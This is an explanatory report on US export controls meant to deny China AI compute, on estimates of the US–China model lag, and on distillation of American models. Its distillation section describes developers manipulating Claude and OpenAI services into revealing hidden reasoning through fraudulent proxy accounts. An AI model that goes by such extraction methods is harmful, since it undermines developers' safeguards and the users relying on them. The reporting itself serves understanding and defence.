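# How large and durable an AI lead must be to justify compute denial

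## What are an AI lead and compute denial?

Compute denial means keeping a rival from the computing power that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) requires. The United States has pursued this policy toward China since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. American companies build the world's most capable AI models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Supporters of denial argue that China will stay behind for longer if it has fewer chips. Opponents point to lost sales, Chinese retaliation and the incentive the restrictions give China to develop its own chip industry. Much of the disagreement is about how large a lead the policy gives the United States and how long that lead lasts.

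### Frontier models and the chips behind them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best that anyone can build at the time. It consists mainly of numbers called parameters. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters.

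By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model on 30 trillion tokens, with 200 billion parameters in use at a time, therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia that features prominently in the export rules, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. One H200 would need almost 2,900 years, and 10,000 working together would need about 104 days. The largest training runs today are bigger than this one.

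Running a finished model also takes chips, because every word of output requires another pass through the model's parameters. A developer with more chips can therefore serve more users, run more AI agents and test more ideas for the next model.

Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, its American rival AMD sells comparable ones, and Google designs its own. All three rely on other companies to manufacture their chips, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and its main manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older machines. US export law also covers many chips that foreign companies make with US technology. This control over a few suppliers lets the US government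 ration AI chips across most of the world.

### Three meanings of "lead"

People use "lead" for three quantities that can move in opposite directions. A lead in time, also called the follower's lag, is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's best model is than the follower's at a given time. The compute gap is the ratio of the leader's AI computing power to the follower's. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) measures the compute gap as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power Chinese firms can use, and projects a ratio between about 6 and 12 for 2027, depending on policy.

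An invented example shows how these can diverge. Suppose at the start of a year the leader's best model can finish tasks that take a person 8 hours, and the follower's best model can finish 4-hour tasks. Both task lengths double every four months, so the follower is four months behind. After eight months the leader finds a better training method, and its task length begins to double every two months. The follower learns the method four months later, and its task length begins to double at the same rate. The follower also buys chips throughout this period.

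| | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task, leader | 8 hours | 128 hours |
| Longest task, follower | 4 hours | 32 hours |
| Lead in months | 4 | 4 |
| Capability gap | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Compute gap | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Officials could correctly reach three different conclusions about the lead, depending on how they measured it. It would be unchanged if they measured it in months, growing if they compared the two models, and shrinking if they counted chips.

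The lead in months matters most for policy, because it measures how long one government has a capability that its rival lacks. The capability gap indicates how much that time is worth. Compute denial directly affects only the compute gap. The number of months it adds depends on how much AI progress comes from chips and how much comes from ideas, which a follower can copy.

### Three channels of denial

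The most direct way to deny a rival compute is to restrict chip sales. A government can require exporters to obtain a licence for each sale and then refuse to grant it. This limits the rival's stock of foreign chips as soon as the refusals begin, though smugglers can evade the restrictions and the rival keeps any chips already delivered.

A country that cannot buy AI chips can try to make them, but it needs lithography machines and many other tools, along with spare parts and engineers to service them. Withholding these denies compute more slowly than withholding chips, because it limits what the rival's factories can produce years later. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. Chinese factories have instead bought the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type.

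Developers can also use remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre in another country without importing the chips. A developer in Beijing can send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and copy the finished parameters home. A ban on shipping chips to China doesn't prevent this because the chips never enter China. Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, describe one supplier, the Singapore company Megaspeed, which sells Chinese firms remote use of advanced chips. US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed for possibly diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China.

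Blocking one channel does less to deny compute if another stays open. A Chinese developer that can rent 10,000 chips in Johor has little reason to smuggle them into Shenzhen, and one that can buy good chips from Huawei has less reason to do either.

### From "a couple of generations" to "as large of a lead as possible"

Before 2022, the United States tried to keep a roughly constant lead over China in chips rather than the longest lead possible. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described this older approach as a "sliding scale" under which "we need to stay only a couple of generations ahead" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). A new generation of chips has typically arrived about every two years, so a couple of generations meant roughly four years. As American technology advanced, exporters could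 sell China better chips, provided the lead stayed about the same.

Sullivan then dropped that standard. He argued that some technologies, including the most advanced processors and memory, support so many others that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also said the restrictions that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year showed that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and degrade its military over time, as well as keep technology out of its hands. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.

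Sullivan was talking about a lead in chips, which is different from a lead in AI models. A country can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in AI if it rents or smuggles foreign chips and copies foreign methods. Sullivan linked the two more closely in an October 2024 address, when he said that developing advanced AI "requires large volumes of advanced chips" (reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024).

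The "as large as possible" standard also has no stopping point. Under the old standard, officials could tell when a restriction had done enough. Under the new one, any increase in the lead, however small, counts in favour of denial, so officials need another test to decide whether the increase is worth the drawbacks.

American policy has since moved partway back. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal note on JD Supra. Nvidia had already followed the H200's generation, Hopper, with a faster one called Blackwell, so the decision resembled the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also favours a relative standard. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the United States should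 be first in line for the best chips and able to get "more of them than any other country". Either a one-month lead or a five-year lead would satisfy that principle.

### The rules in December 2026

Exporting advanced AI chips to China requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. For the most powerful chips BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses a licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Since 15 January 2026 BIS has judged applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this class to chips with a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions,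 multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

The exporter has to meet further conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.
- Sales to China may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance before they leave.
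- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, Huamani and Rugaber report from a congressional release. Tencent was approved for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. These approvals only permit sales, and Beijing must also approve the imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first limited deliveries only in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt would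 be permanent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS decides applications case by case rather than banning these supplies outright. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The requirement does not cover recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies.

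According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that operators have linked to work as a unit. That is about 760 high-end AI chips, based on a conversion in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a note on an earlier rule, which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 chips. The training run that takes 10,000 H200s 104 days would take 760 of them nearly four years. Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for small models and experiments, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model in a useful time.

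The November rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. It gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to get advanced chips made at foreign factories. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS had never enforced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the November rule, said the day after it took effect that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

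The chipmaking equipment controls that BIS has built up since 2022 remain, and Congress is considering a tougher law, the MATCH Act. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) says the bill would cover immersion DUV systems, the most capable machines China can still buy from ASML, and would give allies 150 days to align their own controls. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December.

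### Why a few months might matter

An AI lead depends on more than chips. A developer can gain some of a rival's progress without repeating all of the work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is often used by fast followers, developers that copy the leader's advances soon after they appear and at lower cost. It tends to shorten a lead even while the compute gap stays wide.

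Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, could have the opposite effect. Rhodium Group treats it as a spectrum. Leading developers have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. "Full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human work, is not yet possible but may be close. An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress accelerate sharply. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to dominate all others.

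These ideas explain why some people would give up a lot for a short lead. If an intelligence explosion is coming, the country that enters it a few months early might end up with far more capable AI than its rivals, and perhaps even a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, and many China hawks argue that the United States has limited time to use its advantage in chips before full recursive self-improvement arrives. Huang expects recursive self-improvement to be another step in normal AI development. On that view, a month's lead is worth only what the United States can do in that month, and this benefit has to be weighed against lost revenue and a more self-reliant China.

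Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead and Huang wants America to be first, but neither standard includes a number. To judge whether compute denial is justified, a government needs to know how many months of lead, held for how long, would outweigh the drawbacks.

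## How far ahead is the United States now?

In 2026, most researchers and officials who measured the gap put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. A few put the gap at weeks, or close to a year. They often assessed the same models but disagreed because they tested different skills or counted the months from different dates.

### Epoch AI's common scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag had stayed between four and 14 months. Epoch scored each model's capability and compared the dates on which the two countries reached similar scores.

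The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, can't rank models over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Testers also run different benchmarks on different models. Epoch gets around both problems with item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search for three sets of numbers: the capability of each model (C), the difficulty of each benchmark (D), and a slope (a) for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

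score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 27%, and one at 152 about 80%. Epoch looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the full method, which uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it.

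For each day since 2023, Epoch then takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long ago the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum arose because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. In December 2025 the lag was at least eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was released in April and scored 146.8 points. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, among the best Chinese models at the time, scored 145.3. The measured lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it can drop by months at once.

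The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's error range for DeepSeek-V3.2, another leading Chinese model of late 2025, ran from 141.0 to 147.2. According to Epoch, the best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a six-point range in one model's score corresponds to a range of about five months in the estimated lag.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by Epoch on 29 May, gives a more recent figure. It compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. This lag has stayed close to the US–China one because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American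 ones are closed. Epoch put the average capability gap over the same period at eight points. At the older pace of 14 points a year, American developers would have needed seven months to gain eight points. If they gained them in about four, the frontier was moving much faster, and each month of lag meant a larger difference in capability.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of Epoch's index in November. On 4 November, Epoch changed how it calculates the index, mainly to improve the error ranges.

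### Government tests

Epoch relies heavily on public benchmarks, which the developers whose models it ranks can see. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs its own tests and keeps some of the tasks secret. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It combined the results using a simpler version of Epoch's formula, in which every task has the same slope, and gave the five fields equal weight. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

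DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A selection of CAISI's scores, with GPT-5.5 as the American model, shows where the other six months came from:

| Benchmark | Who can see the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97% | 100% |
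| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | A few outside parties | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI only | 44% | 78% |

Both models score close to full marks in mathematics, so that test barely separates them. In software, where the results are more informative, V4 was seven points behind on public bug reports and 34 points behind on a test it could not have seen. Developers can train on public benchmarks or very similar tasks, so a good score on them may not carry over to new work.

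CAISI gave V4 an overall score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Every 400 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it had a possible reason to choose tests that favoured American models. However, it committed to the benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure that it was running V4 properly.

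The lag was shorter for the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four in hacking. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models in mathematics when CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI supplied, but its scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 80% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

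Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the larger Kimi K3 a month later, on 16 July. Within a week, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint test of its hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, the testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

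In the other part, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability.

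The two institutes called the results preliminary and did not express them as a lag in months. In a separate estimate, UK AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Why voters see a smaller gap

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index suggests that the American lead has shrunk. It estimated that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from more than 30% in May 2023 to 2.7% by March 2026, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The figure compares scores on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer.

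Later rankings give a similar result. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's main table with 1,527 points in the week of 16–22 November, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488. The 39-point difference is 2.6% of Kimi K3's score.

That percentage has no useful meaning, because Arena uses a version of the Elo scale from chess, whose zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though no votes had changed. Only the difference in points matters, because it gives the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model. For a 39-point difference, that chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or 56%.

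A 56% win rate can hide a large difference in ability. People mostly ask chatbots for things that many models do well, such as an email or a short script, so voters choose based on tone, length or layout. When the question is hard, few voters can check the answers. If two models differ on only one question in ten, and voters choose at random on the other nine, a model that wins every question where they differ still gets only 55% of the vote.

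Comparisons between American models show the same effect. In the November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of Epoch's index, had 1,503 points, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. Since the votes don't separate these two models, they are a poor way to measure a six-month lag.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a much harder benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other company, American or Chinese, was Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on Arena, with 10.9%, so the American lead on the hardest work belongs to two companies. Safety filters lowered the scores of Astra and Fable 5.2 by stopping them from attempting some of the biology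 and hacking tasks.

### Coding and other skills

Kimi K3's release in July showed that the size of the American lead depends on the skill being measured. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) drew on Arena's rankings, including one for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 ranked first there with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. Like Axios, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, and he called the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead out of date.

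*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the AI commentator scaling01 (2026), measured Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. The lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, and its compilers set the weights by hand. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. That range is less exact than it looks because Kimi K3's ECI score was a preliminary calculation from a handful of benchmarks.

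Coding is still a serious measure because software is one of the most valuable uses of AI and coding skill helps developers build the next model. A Chinese company that wants a website or a routine program may already have AI as good as any an American company can buy. But coding is also the field in which developers publish the most results and can most easily train for the test. In November Alibaba said that its new Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Given CAISI's experience with V4, such a claim should be tested on unseen tasks before anyone uses it to estimate how far China lags.

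### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking, meaning they give the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now matches. The forward-looking lag, which is how long China will need to match today's best American model, matters more for policy. The two are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady pace. If American developers have recently sped up and Chinese developers have not, the forward-looking lag is longer.

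Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had about 155.5 points in July. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that rate the company would need about five months to gain the remaining 5.5. A trend line fitted to its models reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's release. A line fitted to the best Chinese models from all developers reaches it in March 2027, 11 months after the release, with a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months. One exceptional Chinese model could overturn these forecasts.

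The lag is six weeks longer if it is counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's employees got access to a version of Mythos Preview, instead of from the date the first outside users did. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring, estimates the lag at under two months for released models but about six months when internal ones are included, assuming that Moonshot releases its models within weeks of finishing them. Nobody outside the companies can check this for either country. Internal models matter most if the leader's main advantage is using AI to speed up its own research, because it can start doing that before it sells anything.

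### A range for late 2026

The main estimates compare as follows. The lags for GLM-5.2 come from the release dates of the models that CAISI matched it with.

| Estimate | Chinese models | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some unseen tasks | 8 |
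| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall ability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Trend of best Chinese models | ECI, time to match Mythos Preview | 11 (forecast) |

A defensible range for the backward-looking lag in late 2026 is four to eight months, with a central estimate of about six. This range relies more on broad tests and unseen tasks than on votes and developers' own results. Some informed observers think the lag is shorter, including Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and thought Kimi K3 had cut it to three to five months. Others expect it to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could reach nine months as Chinese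 developers contend with export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The uncertainty is at least two months in either direction, a third of the central figure, and probably more. The broad estimates were made between May and July, and developers in both countries have since released stronger models. The forward-looking lag is harder to estimate. Nine to 12 months fits the forecasts for Mythos Preview, but the true figure could easily be six months or 14.

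The range also leaves the capability gap uncertain. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months, so the leader's model could handle tasks two to four times as long as the follower's can.

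## How much of a lead does distillation erase?

Distillation probably shortens the American lead by one to six months. Nobody has measured the effect directly, so this range is based on a few reported delays, some small experiments and the judgement of people with a stake in the answer. US officials and Anthropic consider distillation a major reason Chinese developers stay only about six months behind despite having far fewer chips. If they are right, protecting American models better would lengthen the lead without any new limits on chips.

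### Copying a model from the outside

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. A developer that owns both can train the student on the teacher's internal calculations, including the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, as the Frontier Model Forum explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). An outsider using the teacher's public service sees only the words it produces, which are less informative but still enough to train a student.

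The outsider first needs prompts that exercise the skills it wants to copy, and real users are a good source. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi fed their own customers' conversations into Claude and kept the replies. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach it through proxy services, which resell access from thousands of fake accounts.

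A student model can learn more from a teacher's reasoning than from its answers alone. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and these show the student how to reach an answer. American developers therefore hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary. Some Chinese developers got around this by instructing Claude to write out its reasoning as part of the reply. Others found ways to make the service reveal reasoning that it had hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort against its own models, which began in the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the protected text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

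The outsider then discards bad examples. It can run the teacher's code to see whether it works, check math answers against known solutions, and use a strong model to grade the rest. According to Anthropic, Z.AI also used Claude to judge outputs and clean up the reasoning it had collected.

Finally, the student trains on what remains. It reads a prompt and predicts the teacher's response one token at a time, and the training adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's actual tokens more likely. The quantity it minimises is the average, over all tokens in the response, of

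loss = −ln p(teacher's next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Each of the teacher's tokens adds 2.3 to the total loss if the student gave it a 10% chance, but only 0.1 if the student gave it a 90% chance. After enough examples, the student tends to reason as the teacher does, even on questions that neither has seen.

### Why copying costs less than discovery

Without a teacher model, developers usually train a model in a new skill with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Learning is slow when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens. It must generate about 20 million tokens per success. A teacher that solves the task half the time needs about 40,000 tokens to produce a worked solution,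 and it generates them on its owner's chips.

Reinforcement learning also gives the model little information per attempt, often just "pass" or "fail", while a worked solution gives it a correction at every token. Someone also has to invent the tasks and graders, which takes many failed attempts, but a follower can have the teacher model write those as well. Anthropic's earlier account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning.

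DeepSeek has published the clearest comparison of the two methods. Its January 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason, describes two improved versions of a much smaller model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other on about 800,000 examples it had produced with R1.

| Test | Small model, reinforcement learning | Small model, trained on R1's outputs | R1 |
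|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics) | 47% | 73% | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 55% | 62% | 72% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40% | 57% | 66% |

The distilled model outperformed the model trained with reinforcement learning on every test and took far less computing power to train, but it scored below its teacher on every test. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

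### What the student learns

A student model can learn a way of reasoning from few examples. In *s1*, a 2025 paper, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They recorded a Google model's reasoning on those 1,000 questions and used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples gave little further improvement.

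The student could learn this fast because it already knew a great deal of mathematics from its original training. The examples taught it to use that knowledge by checking its work and trying another approach when one failed. Facts transfer less easily. In DeepSeek's comparison, the student came within seven points of R1 in mathematics but was more than nine points behind on science questions, which require more knowledge. A small model has less room to store facts, and a student learns only the facts that appear in its examples.

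Distillation can give a model skills it did not have. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by letting models attempt each problem many times. Models trained with reinforcement learning were more reliable on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. Distilled models solved problems that the originals could not. Anthropic reports that in its own unpublished experiments, student models gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when their training examples contained little about either subject, and that they did not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

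These experiments mostly used small student models and questions with short, checkable answers. Frontier developers now compete on tasks that take many hours, where a model has to use tools, recover from errors and keep track of a large project. Anthropic says distillation also produced significant gains in agent tasks and coding in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. It did not publish the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the students came to Claude.

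In American tests, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 fell much further behind on PortBench's unseen tasks than on most public benchmarks. This may be a sign that distillation taught them to copy a teacher model's behaviour on familiar tasks, but training on public benchmarks without a teacher would produce the same pattern.

### The reported campaigns

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all spoke publicly about distillation in February 2026. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported one campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI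 complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

By September, Anthropic's figures were much higher. It had found campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February and gave counts for five of them.

| Developer | February count | September count | Period of September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
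| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none | |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic says the company used them to train three generations of its Qwen models. SenseTime and MiniMax collected Claude's outputs less directly, SenseTime by buying transcripts from data vendors and MiniMax by setting up a shell company that resold access to American models.

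The counts are a better measure of effort than of effect. An exchange is one request and one reply, and a single coding session can contain hundreds of them. Not all of this traffic became training data. Moonshot, for example, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of them for training. More exchanges also don't reliably mean a better model. In February, Anthropic had attributed almost 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek had one of the leading Chinese models at the time.

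The US government added its own accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed the models each company had targeted. They accused DeepSeek of organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' approach, and said the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost excluded the cost of data it had obtained this way.

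The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026).

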